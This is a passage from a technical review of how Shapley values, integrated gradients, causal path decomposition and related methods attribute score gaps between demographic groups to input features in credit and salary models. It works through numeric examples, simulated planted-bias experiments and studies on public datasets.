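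Now take (1, 1). Group B's attributions are all zero, because its values are the baseline's. For group A, switching x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 1 or 3, depending on whether x₂ has already changed, and switching x₂ from 1 to 3 adds 2 or 4. The gap shares are 2 and 3. Integrated gradients give the same numbers as the Shapley value from both baselines. For any baseline (b₁, b₂), the shares are

$$G_1=2.5+0.5\,b_2-b_1,\qquad G_2=2.5-0.5\,b_2+b_1$$

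A baseline of (0, 5) assigns the whole gap to x₁, and a baseline of (3, 1) assigns it all to x₂. Every baseline on the straight line through the two groups' values assigns 2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. This is one reason to build the baseline from the applicants rather than from a convenient point such as zero.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares several baselines for the same neural network and concludes that none of the resulting explanations is wrong, because each answers a different question. An input may look important only because its value is far from the baseline, or unimportant only because its value is close to it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the gradients accumulated along the path. An applicant with exactly the baseline income therefore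 gets an attribution of zero for income, however much the model depends on it.

One response is expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data and, according to *FRInGe* (2026), gives more stable results. The analyst still has to choose which data to draw them from. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) suggests making that choice to suit the question. To explain why one person got a different decision from another, the analyst would use the other person's values as the baseline. To find which inputs matter most for a group gap, the analyst would draw replacement values from the whole population.

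An operator who tracks shares over time should keep the baseline fixed, or recompute earlier months' shares whenever the baseline changes. In the example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lowers x₁'s share from 2.5 to 2, even though the model and the applicants stay the same.

### Filling in absent features

The Shapley formula given earlier uses marginal filling-in, which takes values for an applicant's missing features from the baseline rows, regardless of the applicant's other values. Conditional filling-in draws the missing values from people who match the applicant on the features already included. Many papers call these two versions interventional and observational, respectively.

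Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the score equals x₁, and group A averages 10 points more than group B. Marginal filling-in draws a missing x₁ from everyone, regardless of x₂, so x₂ never changes the prediction. The gap shares are 10 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Conditional filling-in draws x₁ only from people with the same x₂, who all have the same x₁. Either input alone then determines the score, so the whole change goes to whichever comes first. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the shares are 5 and 5.

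Researchers disagree about which answer is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal filling-in for almost all uses, because conditional filling-in treats association as causation. In the example, conditional filling-in assigns half the gap to an input that the model ignores.

Datta and colleagues show why dividing a gap between correlated inputs can matter in law. In their example, a moving company's hiring system receives each applicant's sex and lifting ability, and hires 20 percent of the women. Replacing every woman's recorded sex with a random value does not change how many are hired, but replacing her lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 percent. The company may be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity, but not the use of sex. A method that divided the gap between the two inputs because they are correlated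 would attribute part of it to sex.

Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had risk management in mind, argue against marginal filling-in because it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 60 with x₂ = 50 when one is a copy of the other. There is no reason to expect sensible output on such inputs. For example, a second model that computes 4x₁ − 3x₂ gives every applicant the same score as the first, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. But its marginal gap shares are 40 and −30 instead of 10 and 0. The conditional shares are 5 and 5 for both models.

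Marginal shares can differ greatly between two models that make identical decisions, and a developer can shift the attribution of a gap from one input to another without changing anyone's score. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers manipulated SHAP explanations to hide discriminatory behaviour.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. Marginal values are true to the model because they depend on what it computes, while conditional values are true to the data because they also depend on how the inputs vary together. The two agree when the inputs are uncorrelated. In one of their examples, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each input averages 0, and the applicant has the value 1 for every input. With no correlation, both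 versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions become 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

They also tested the two versions on real data, starting with a linear model trained to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with the inputs, and lowered the importance of the inputs themselves.

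One experiment compared marginal and conditional attributions using a logistic regression fitted to LendingClub loan data. Each applicant's features were ranked by each type of attribution, then set to their average values one at a time in ranked order, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test favours marginal attributions almost by definition, since in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution equals the change from setting it to its average. But the result does show that conditional attributions are a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

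The conditional version did better in the third test. Chen and colleagues used gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did. But the marginal version did about equally well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated inputs. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

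For a lender, marginal shares show which inputs the model uses to produce the gap, while conditional shares can show which inputs carry information about sex. An analyst can add sex to the data as a column the model does not use, and conditional filling-in will give it a share if the other inputs predict it. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a check for hidden dependence, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

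In practice, the choice between marginal and conditional filling-in often depends on the software's default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of the common tools default to marginal filling-in, but regards the choice as unsettled. The conditional version requires estimating how the missing features are distributed for every combination of included ones, which is hard to do accurately with many inputs.

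Some methods use knowledge of how the inputs are related. *RelShap* (2026) handles inputs derived from other inputs, such as an income band calculated from income. In a linear model, it moves half of the derived input's attribution to the original. If the marginal gap shares are 12 points for income and 8 for the band, they become 16 and 4.

Asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains. With marginal filling-in this makes no difference in a linear model, where order does not matter. With conditional filling-in it can change everything, as the example with the copied input shows:

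| Rule | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional, all orders | 5 | 5 |
| Conditional, x₁ causes x₂ | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional, x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 10 |

The last row attributes the whole gap to x₂, which the model does not use. This is sensible if the difference between the groups originates in x₂, but misleading if the analyst wants to know which part of the model to change.

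### Jumps in the score

For decision trees, as for approvals, integrated gradients give shares that don't add up to the gap. Suppose a tree adds 40 points for incomes of at least 55 thousand. Everyone in group A earns 60 thousand and everyone in group B earns 50 thousand, so the gap is 40 points. The shares from integrated gradients add up to 0, whereas Shapley values attribute all 40 points to income. This is why analysts use Shapley values for the tree ensembles that are common in lending.

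Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their slope changes suddenly where the pieces meet, but their score does not. The attributions still add up for these networks.

A very steep slope can make the estimated attribution inaccurate, because software approximates the integral from a limited number of points. Suppose a neural network replaces the tree's jump with a ramp from 54.5 to 55.5 thousand, and the path runs from a baseline of 40 thousand to an applicant with 60 thousand. The exact attribution is 40. With ten evenly spaced points from 42 to 60 thousand, none lies on the ramp and the estimate is 0. If the ten points run from 41 to 59 thousand instead, the one at 55 thousand lies on the ramp and the estimate is 80. An analyst can catch both errors by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the score, and can reduce them by using more points.

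The straight path can also pass through inputs that make no sense. For a yes-or-no field such as home ownership, it includes applicants who are half owners. The training data contain no such people, so the attribution partly depends on model behaviour that was never checked against data.

### A zero for the protected attribute

If a model receives sex as an input, an auditor can compute the attributions for sex directly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that attributions of zero prove the model treats men and women the same only under narrow conditions. The result first appeared in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023).

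The lemma covers linear models with independent inputs, one of which is the protected attribute. For such a model, the protected attribute's Shapley value is zero for everyone if and only if the scores are statistically independent of the group. The proof uses the fact that an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value for that input and the average. If people differ on the protected attribute, its Shapley value can be zero for everyone only if its weight is zero. The score then depends only on the other inputs, which are independent of the group.

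Real inputs are rarely independent. If a lender's model uses years in the job but not sex, sex has a marginal Shapley value of zero, however large a gap between men and women the years in the job produce. Conditional filling-in would often give sex a nonzero value, because sex predicts years in the job. Both versions fail on Ferrara's counterexample.

In the counterexample, x₁ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, so one group has the value 1 and the other has the value 4. The score depends only on x₁. Take 600 + 30x₁ as an example:

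| Group | Scores | Average | Approved at a cut-off of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² = 1 | 570 and 630 | 600 | 0% |
| x₁² = 4 | 540 and 660 | 600 | 50% |

The protected attribute's marginal Shapley value is zero because the model does not use it. Its conditional value is also zero, because x₁ averages zero in both groups, so knowing a person's group does not change the expected score. But the lender approves half of one group and none of the other.

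Ferrara's thesis proposes a stricter standard, equal treatment, which a model meets if the attributions of its inputs, taken together, are statistically independent of the group. Since the attributions add up to the score, the scores are then independent of the group too. The reverse does not hold, because two features with opposite effects can leave both groups with the same scores but different attributions.

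To run the test, an analyst trains a second classifier to predict a person's group from the attributions. If the attributions are independent of the group, no classifier can do better than chance. But chance-level performance doesn't prove independence, because the classifier may be too simple to detect a dependence. Ferrara's main experiments use logistic regression, which does no better than chance on the thesis's own counterexample. The attributions there are ±30 in one group and ±60 in the other, so no linear rule ranks one group above the other.

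### Shares and causes

A gap share measures how the model turns a difference in inputs into a difference in scores, but it does not explain why the inputs differ. If income accounts for 20 points of a gap, the groups' incomes may differ because of unequal pay, age or hours of work, and the share is 20 points in each case.

A feature's gap share also does not measure whether the model's weights are right. In the credit example, group B averages 0.5 more late payments. Suppose the lender's past records overstate defaults in that group. A model that does not receive the group can reproduce the inflated default rate by putting more weight on late payments. If this raises the penalty from 20 to 30 points per late payment, the feature's gap share rises from 10 to 15 points. All 15 points appear to come from late payments, although 5 come from the bias in the records. The same error arises in simulations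 with deliberately added label bias.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that this limit is permanent. Whether a model's explanations treat groups alike depends on what would happen if a person's group were different, which cannot be determined from observational data without causal assumptions.

Several definitions of fairness make such assumptions explicit. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) summarises one of them, the absence of unresolved discrimination. It requires every causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome to pass through a resolving variable, such as department in the Berkeley admissions data. To apply a definition like this, an analyst needs to know how much of the gap arises through each path.

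Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, divide the gap among paths instead of features. Their method needs a causal diagram, in which arrows point from causes to effects, covering the protected attribute, the inputs and the prediction. Experts can draw it, or an algorithm can learn it from the training data. The method then works in three steps:

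1. It lists the paths that connect the protected attribute to the prediction and can make the two statistically dependent.
2. It fits a model that predicts each input on these paths from the variables just before it.
3. It computes Shapley values with paths as the players. Along the included paths, the applicant's true group determines the inputs. Along the others, a randomly drawn group does.

The contributions add up to the gap. Suppose that in the credit example every extra 10 thousand of income reduces late payments by 0.2. Group A earns 10 thousand more than group B and has 0.5 fewer late payments, so income accounts for 0.2 of those 0.5 late payments, or 6 points at 30 points per late payment. The same data could fit a diagram with the arrow reversed, in which each late payment reduces income by 4 thousand, perhaps because landlords and employers check credit records.

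| Path from group to score | Points if income affects late payments | Points if late payments affect income |
|---|---|---|
| Through income only | 20 | 16 |
| Through late payments only | 9 | 15 |
| Through income, then late payments | 6 | – |
| Through late payments, then income | – | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 35 |

The feature shares are still 20 points for income and 15 for late payments. The paths also show that, if income affects late payments, raising group B's incomes to group A's level would close 26 points of the gap, not 20. But this extra information comes from the direction of the arrow between the two features, which the analyst has to supply.

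When the direction of an arrow in the causal graph is unknown, Pan and colleagues merge the inputs involved and report one contribution for the group. Their method also includes paths that run backwards from the protected attribute, for example when a third factor influences both the attribute and the score. Earlier methods for measuring path-specific effects followed only arrows leading away from the attribute. Interpreting the contributions causally also requires that no unmeasured factor influences two of the inputs.

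Pan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known path contributions. Its normalised error was 0.06 to 0.10, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for path-specific effects. In theory the contributions add up to the gap exactly, but their sum was off by 7 to 10 percent of the gap on census income data and by 6 to 15 percent on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. The sum of path-specific effects was off by 23 to 29 percent on the census data and 59 to 66 percent on COMPAS. No true diagram exists for these real datasets, so Pan and colleagues took the census diagram from earlier work and, for COMPAS, used an algorithm-learned diagram that they corrected with expert knowledge.

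A path method can show how much of a gap runs from one feature through another. In a health survey of 14,704 people, a model predicted 15-year survival for white and non-white participants. Marginal Shapley values attributed 0.0318 of the gap between the groups to economic status, measured by a poverty index and eligibility for food programmes, and 0.0099 to the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. The path method found that 0.0031 of the gap ran from economic status through the sedimentation rate. A list of feature shares would make that part look like a purely medical difference.

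### When the inputs cannot be altered

Both Shapley values and path decomposition require running the model on altered inputs, but an outside auditor may have only the applications and final decisions. In other cases, a loan officer makes the final decision after reading the model's score and meeting the applicant.

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) measures the gap as mutual information, the number of bits that the decision reveals about a person's group. It then uses partial information decomposition, which separates information that two variables share from information that only one of them has. It bases a feature's contribution on the information about the group that the feature and the decision share, and divides the total among features using a Shapley calculation over sets of them.

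Their first example again has a copied input. The group Z and an ability U are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1. Two course scores both equal Z + U, and the decision equals the first score. A decision of 0 or 2 reveals the group, while a decision of 1, which occurs half the time, reveals nothing, so the decision carries ½ bit about the group on average. Altering the inputs shows that the first score contributes ½ bit and the second contributes 0. The method based on shared information gives each score ¼ bit because the two are identical in the data.

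Dutta and colleagues use the example to warn that an admissions office that sees contributions of ½ and 0 for the two courses might drop the first and retrain on the second, which would leave the gap in place.

In a second example, one course score is Z + U, the other is U alone, and the decision is the first minus the second. The decision therefore equals Z and reveals the group completely. The second score contains no information about the group, so a screen for proxies would pass it. Both methods nevertheless assign it ¼ bit and the first score ¾ bit, because subtracting ability from the first score leaves only the group.

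A decision rule that uses the group as an input can discriminate without producing any gap. Dutta and colleagues describe a rule that admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other. The method that alters the inputs detects this discrimination, attributing ½ bit to the group and −½ bit to the score. The second method attributes zero to both inputs because the decisions alone carry no information about the group.

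Usefully, the method's contributions can add up to less than the total. The difference is information about the group that the decision contains and the recorded inputs do not, so it may come from a human decision-maker who took sex into account. However, bits have no sign, so the contributions do not show which group is disadvantaged. The method also needs a lot of computation when there are many features, and it works best when inputs take few values. Dutta and colleagues demonstrate it on 10,000 artificial admissions records with three features.

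### Direct and indirect gaps in linear models

With a linear model, an analyst can use a formula to separate the effect of the protected attribute from the effect of the other inputs. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, measure unfairness as the average squared Wasserstein distance between each group's score distribution and a distribution midway between the groups' distributions. Assuming that each group's inputs are normally distributed, they split this measure into four parts.

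Suppose a model scores two equally large groups, A and B, and includes sex as an input. The sex term takes 15 points off group A's scores, while the other inputs put group A 35 points ahead on average, so the average gap is 20 points. Scores have a standard deviation of 50 in group A and 70 in group B.

| Part | Where it comes from | Points squared |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mean | The weight on sex | 56.25 |
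| Indirect mean | Different averages of the other inputs | 306.25 |
| Interaction | The two effects reinforcing or offsetting each other | −262.5 |
| Indirect structural | Different spreads of scores | 100 |
| Total | | 200 |

The first three parts add up to 100, which is the contribution of the 20-point gap in averages. The other 100 comes from the spreads, which gap shares would leave out. If the lender deleted the sex term and left the other weights alone, the total would rise to about 406, because the term had been offsetting part of the indirect gap.

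In practice a developer would retrain the model without the protected attribute, and Tierny and colleagues report the effect on three datasets. They compare the share of each group that falls below a given score, and measure disparity as the largest difference between the groups at any score. For the grades of US law students, grouped by race, removing race cut the difference from 0.43 to 0.13. For violent crime in US communities, grouped by the size of their Black population, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. For the blood pressure of intensive-care patients, grouped by ethnicity, it fell from 0.15 to 0.14. Most of the disparity in the last two cases came through the other inputs.

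The formula also gives approximate contributions for single inputs. These add up only if the inputs are uncorrelated within each group. Otherwise, there are extra terms for pairs of inputs, including one for correlations that differ between the groups. Even when the inputs are uncorrelated, the part due to spreads is approximate because the exact expression contains a square root that does not split into a sum.

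## Simulations in which the cause of the bias was planted

Nobody knows the right way to divide a gap among input features for real applicants, so an analyst can't check the shares. Simulated applicants make a check possible, because the analyst can put an error into one group's data and see whether the shares trace the gap to it. SHAP was tested this way with a simulated lender, and Ghosh and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a simulated model that predicts salaries.

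### The simulated lender

The lender has 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Each applicant has four hidden traits (income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency), which are random numbers between 0 and 1. The simulation multiplies the four together, and the 40 percent of applicants with the lowest products default. Sex has no effect on the traits or on who defaults, so any gap between men's and women's scores must come from chance or an error.

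The lender never sees the traits. It sees four features that depend on them, with some random noise:

| Feature | How it depends on the hidden traits |
|---|---|
| Job history | Runs from 0 to 12 and rises with income stability |
| Reported income | 10,000 plus 90,000 × income amount |
| Credit inquiries | More when income amount exceeds spending restraint |
| Late payments | More when consistency is low, and slightly more when income stability is low |

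The model is XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees. It has 500 trees, and each splits on only one feature, so the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. This makes the test easy, because the baseline cancels out of the gap shares as it does in a linear model.

The model's output is the log-odds of default. SHAP subtracts men's average from women's, so a positive gap means that women get a higher predicted risk. There are seven scenarios:

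| Scenario | Planted error | Women's predicted risk compared with men's | Features with a clear share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | About the same | None |
| B | Women's reported income is too low | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments are too few | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Some of women's defaults are missing | About the same | None |
| E | As D, and the model gets an input correlated with sex | Lower | The new input |
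| F | As E, and women's job history is too short | About the same | The new input (lower risk) and job history (higher risk) |
| G | As F, and the model gets sex as an input | Lower | Sex (lower risk) and job history (higher risk) |

### Errors in an input

In scenario B, the simulation subtracts a random amount of up to 30,000 from each woman's reported income. Men report about 55,000 on average and women about 40,000. The model predicts a higher risk for women, and the explanation correctly attributes nearly all of the gap to reported income.

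Scenario C tests whether the method also works for a different feature and a bias in the opposite direction. The simulation removes up to two late payments from each woman's record. Women now get a lower predicted risk than men, and late payments account for the gap.

SHAP adds a caveat to scenario B. If women really earned less, reported income would also account for a gap, so the shares cannot show whether the records are wrong or the incomes really differ. Correcting wrong records gives a more accurate model and a smaller gap. If the incomes do differ, the lender instead has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk between two protected groups.

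A lender can sometimes use repayment data to distinguish under-reported income from a real income gap. If women's incomes are under-reported, a woman who reports 40,000 usually earns more than that, so women who report 40,000 default less often than men who report the same amount. If the reports are accurate, the two groups default at about the same rate. Other features can also help. In this simulation, credit inquiries depend on an applicant's true income, so a real income gap would change women's inquiries but a reporting error would not. SHAP's program has a setting for a real income gap, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

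### Errors in the recorded outcomes

In scenario D, the inputs are correct but the lender's records omit some of women's defaults, so 30 percent of women appear to have defaulted, compared with 40 percent of men. The model still gives both sexes the same average score, and no feature accounts for a clear share of any disparity.

This happens because none of the four features is related to sex, so the model cannot link the missing defaults to one sex and spreads the error over everyone. Recorded defaults average 35 percent, so a well-fitted model predicts an average risk of about 35 percent for both men and women, although the true rate is 40 percent for both. An operator who monitors only the group gap would miss that the model understates risk for both groups.

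Scenario E gives the model one more input, a "brand X purchase score" that averages 1 for women and 0 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A randomly chosen woman has a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 81 percent of the time. Shopping at brand X has nothing to do with repaying a loan, but in the lender's records people with high scores seem to default less, because more of them are women. The model learns this pattern and predicts lower risk for women, and the explanation attributes the gap to the brand X score.

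That accurately describes how the model works, but it could easily mislead someone looking for the faulty data. The brand X scores are correct, and the error is in the outcome column. Reported income in scenario B and the brand X score in scenario E look the same in the shares, although the first is a faulty input and the second is a proxy feature that has absorbed an error from elsewhere. SHAP notes that any input sufficiently correlated with sex can act as such a proxy.

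### Two errors that cancel

Scenario F keeps the missing defaults and the brand X score, and also subtracts up to two points from each woman's job history. Shorter job histories raise women's predicted risk, while the brand X score lowers it. These effects roughly cancel, so the average gap is close to zero, but both still appear in the gap shares.

A woman who has not shopped at brand X gets no benefit from the missing defaults, but the model still penalises her for the error in her job history. According to SHAP, she receives a worse credit score than she should, although women as a group do not.

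In scenario F the errors cancel only on average, but *Beyond Demographic Parity* gives an example in which they cancel across the whole distribution of scores. The score is the sum of two inputs. In one group, the first input is a random number between −3 and −1 and the second is a random number that averages 2. In the other group, the two inputs' distributions are swapped. The groups' scores have identical distributions, but the gap shares are 4 and −4 when attributions are measured from a common baseline. The paper instead measures each group's attributions from that group's own averages, which removes these shares and leaves only a difference in the shape of the attributions' distributions.

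### Adding sex to separate the two kinds of error

In scenario F, an analyst who did not know about the planted errors would see shares for job history and the brand X score, but could not tell whether each came from a faulty input or from faulty outcomes. In scenario G, the analyst uses SHAP's proposed way to find out, which is to train a second model that receives sex as an input and compare its shares with the first model's. The second model has a larger group gap, but it is used only for diagnosis.

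When sex is added to the model, the brand X score's entire share of the disparity moves to sex, while job history's share does not change. SHAP therefore attributes the brand X share to errors in the outcomes and the job history share to errors in the input. The method works because sex identifies exactly whose defaults are missing, while the brand X score does so only roughly and adds nothing once the model has sex. Job history still predicts default among women and among men, so the model keeps using it, including the part that is wrong.

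But sex can receive a share of the disparity even when the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose risk should fall by one point for each year in a job, and the lender records every woman's time in the job as one year too short. A model that receives sex can still predict the outcomes perfectly by subtracting one point per recorded year and another point for each woman to make up for the missing year. Job history then raises women's average risk by one point, and sex lowers it by one point. An analyst who read the share for sex as a sign of missing defaults would be wrong.

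The share for sex in scenario G probably mixes the two effects, because both lower women's risk. SHAP has no scenario in which the model receives sex and the recorded defaults are correct. Such a scenario would show how large the correction for job history is. If women really defaulted less often than men with the same features, that difference would also be attributed to sex. So the comparison can show that the recorded outcomes differ between the sexes in a way the other inputs do not explain, but the analyst still has to find out why.

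### Three days of job seekers

SHAP's planted errors are already in the data when the model learns. Ghosh and colleagues planted theirs after deployment, in the inputs to a finished model. The model predicts the starting salary of engineers, in dollars, from their résumés:

salary = 50,000 + 20,000 × location + 20,000 × education + 5,000 × years of relevant experience + 100 × years of experience + 10,000 × type of engineer

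Location, education and type of engineer each have two possible values, and a postgraduate degree adds $20,000. Sex is not an input, and men and women have the same distribution of every feature. The simulation sends 20,000 new job seekers through the model on each of three days. On the second day, a bug records every woman as having no postgraduate degree. Ghosh and colleagues consider this realistic because the software that reads résumés could temporarily fail this way.

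Ghosh and colleagues tracked the gap with quantile demographic disparity (QDD), using a single bin, which makes it women's average predicted salary minus men's. QDD averaged $156 on day one and −$8,677 on day two, and returned to its normal range on day three, after the bug was gone. They used integrated gradients to divide the gap among the input features. On day one, the shares were spread over several features and none exceeded a few hundred dollars. On day two, education's share was roughly −$8,000, so an engineer would know at once to check that field.

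The reported gap is larger than the description of the experiment implies. In a linear formula, education's share is $20,000 times the difference between the two groups' recorded postgraduate rates. According to the description, 20 percent of job seekers have a postgraduate degree, so the recorded rates on day two should have been 0 for women and about 20 percent for men, and the gap about $4,000. The reported gap is more than twice that, and the paper does not explain the difference. With 10,000 people of each sex, chance might move the gap by several hundred dollars, but not by $4,700.

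The salary distributions point to the same discrepancy. On day one, no $20,000 salary band contains more than about 16 percent of the job seekers. If the bug takes $20,000 from a fifth of the women, it should push at most about 3 percent of women below any given salary. But women's chance of earning more than $100,000 was 8 points lower than men's. Both figures would fit if more than 40 percent of job seekers had a postgraduate degree, or if the degree were worth about twice as much as the formula gives. Ghosh and colleagues released their code, so someone could check. The mismatch does not affect the main finding that education accounts for most of the gap, but it means the experiment does not show that the method correctly measures the size of a planted fault.

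### The threshold table

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether conventional measures would have caught the bug. They turned the predicted salaries into yes-or-no outcomes at three thresholds and calculated the difference between women's and men's rates and the adverse impact ratio. They would flag a disparity at a difference of 20 percentage points or at a ratio of 0.8, the limit used in the four-fifths rule. The table shows the results for day two. The rates in the second and third columns are calculated from the published differences and ratios, and the Z values are from the standard comparison of two proportions, with 10,000 people of each sex.

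| Salary threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Difference (points) | Adverse impact ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 99.1% | 98.6% | −0.6 | 0.99 | −4 |
| $100,000 | 53.7% | 45.4% | −8.3 | 0.85 | −12 |
| $200,000 | 3.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 | 0.66 | −5 |

The difference in rates never reaches 20 points, and the ratio falls below 0.8 only at $200,000. With these alarms, the operator would have noticed the bug only if the threshold was very high. The ratio is lowest there because so few people of either sex are above the threshold.

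The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conventional measures, because their alarms were fixed in advance and QDD's was not. Ghosh and colleagues give no dollar level at which QDD would trigger an alarm, and instead point to its sharp change from one day to the next. The conventional measures also changed sharply. At $100,000, the difference went from +0.9 points on day one to −8.3 on day two, and at all three thresholds the day-two difference is much too large to be due to chance. The table therefore shows that the four-fifths rule is a poor alarm for a sudden fault, but not that approval rates are too insensitive to detect one.

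The conventional measures do not explain a disparity. An operator who knew only that women's rate above $100,000 had fallen would have to search five input fields for the cause. Ghosh and colleagues compute each field's share of the disparity from attributions that the monitoring system already has.

The experiment also shows why the remedy should depend on the cause of the bias. FairCanary, their monitoring system, can use quantile norming, which gives each woman the predicted salary of the man at the same rank. They say this is justified only under certain conditions, one of which is that the bias is equal throughout the disadvantaged group. The planted bug breaks that condition because it lowered predicted salaries only for women with a postgraduate degree. Quantile norming would raise the predicted salaries of women whose records were correct. It would also give the same salary to two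 women with equal experience when only one has the degree, although the degree should add $20,000. Correcting the education field removes the bias without these side effects.

### Faults the simulations do not cover

Both simulations use a model in which every feature has its own separate effect, so neither tests what happens when features interact. With interactions, part of the gap caused by a single planted fault can be attributed to a feature that has no fault. Suppose the score is the product of two inputs, everyone's true values are 2 and 3, and a bug records the first input as 1 for group B. Group A scores 6 and group B scores 3, and the gap of 3 comes entirely from the first input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value attributes 1.5 of the gap to each input, even though the second is correct for everyone. With a baseline of (2, 3), it attributes the whole gap to the first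 input. SHAP's scenarios would look equally good with either baseline.

A good test also needs an input that differs between the groups but that the model has no reason to use, so that its correct share is zero. Among SHAP's scenarios, only G has such an input, the brand X score, and its correct share is zero only because the model also receives sex. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) includes this control without giving the model the group. It draws four random numbers for each of 10,000 simulated people, with the third and fourth correlated, and assigns people to a group according to whether the fourth is positive. The outcome depends on the first three numbers in one version and on only the first two in the other. If the correlation is 0.5, the third number averages 0.8 higher in one group than in the other, so it should account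 for a gap of 0.8 in log-odds in the first version and for nothing in the second. The paper calls a method accountable if the features it identifies are the ones that produce the planted discrimination.

The planted faults are also large, and they affect a whole group from the start. The under-reporting in the SHAP simulation lowers women's average reported income by about 27 percent, and the bug in the salary stream affects every woman with a postgraduate degree for a full day. Neither simulation includes progressively smaller faults to show when the shares become unreliable. A fault that affects only some women is harder to detect, and one that spreads over several months could look like an ordinary change in who applies.

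Finally, every planted fault that the shares detected had moved a group average. Suppose the bug in the salary stream had shuffled education records among women, so that 20 percent still appeared to have a postgraduate degree. Predicted salary would fall by $20,000 for about 16 percent of women and rise by $20,000 for another 16 percent. Education is unrelated to the other features in this simulation, so women's predicted salaries would have the same distribution as before. The group gap, QDD in every bin and education's gap share would all stay near zero. To find the error, someone would have to compare the records with the original résumés.

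## Experiments on public datasets

The cause of every gap is known for simulated applicants, but their inputs are simpler than those of real people, whose age, marital status, job and income are all related. Public datasets contain these relationships but no correct division of the gap among input features, so researchers test the shares indirectly. Some change something that should make little difference, such as the formula or the coding of a field, and check whether the shares move. Others compare the attributions with another measure of unfairness.

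### Shares that move when predictions do not

Begley and colleagues ran their census experiment on 45,222 people with 12 features, including sex. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it a little further with a penalty for any effect of sex on the output. The retrained model was as accurate as the original, and more than 98 percent of its predictions were unchanged. The share for sex fell to zero and the shares for marital status and relationship rose, but the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

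The total barely moved because it depends only on the scores of real people. Women make up about a third of these data, so if 2 percent of all yes-or-no predictions changed, the gap in predicted high earners could move by at most about 6 percentage points. It would move that far only if every change affected a woman and all went in the same direction. The shares add up to the gap, so their sum is limited in a similar way.

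A single feature's share has no such limit, because the Shapley calculation also runs the model on made-up combinations of feature values. To compute the share for sex, for example, it changes some people's sex to female while leaving their relationship field as "husband". The data contain almost no female husbands, so retraining can change the model's output for them with little effect on predictions for real people. The model also loses very little accuracy by ignoring sex, since "husband" already reveals it.

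An operator who retrains regularly could see a similar shift between shares without anyone intending it. Before drawing conclusions from one share, the operator should check the total and the combined share of closely related inputs.

How a field is coded also affects its attribution. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict incomes above $50,000 with XGBoost. They grouped ages into bands, retrained the model, and ranked the inputs for each person by the size of their SHAP values. Age became less important as the number of bands fell. With five or ten bands, it moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. The data have only eight features, but each category of a field such as occupation counts as a separate input. When age had ranked first, it often dropped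 three to five places. The average attribution of race was also smaller in every coding that compared one racial category with all the rest than in a coding with four categories.

Part of this effect is real, since a model that receives only an age band has less information about age. In one example, though, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. When they replaced one person's exact age with the median of one of 12 bands, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth. More generally, someone who controls the inputs to an explanation can distort it.

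They counted an explanation as faithful if its attributions added up to the right yes-or-no prediction. A stricter check compares the sum with the score the deployed model gave. Attributions computed from age bands add up to the score of a person with a slightly different age, so a mismatch reveals the recoding.

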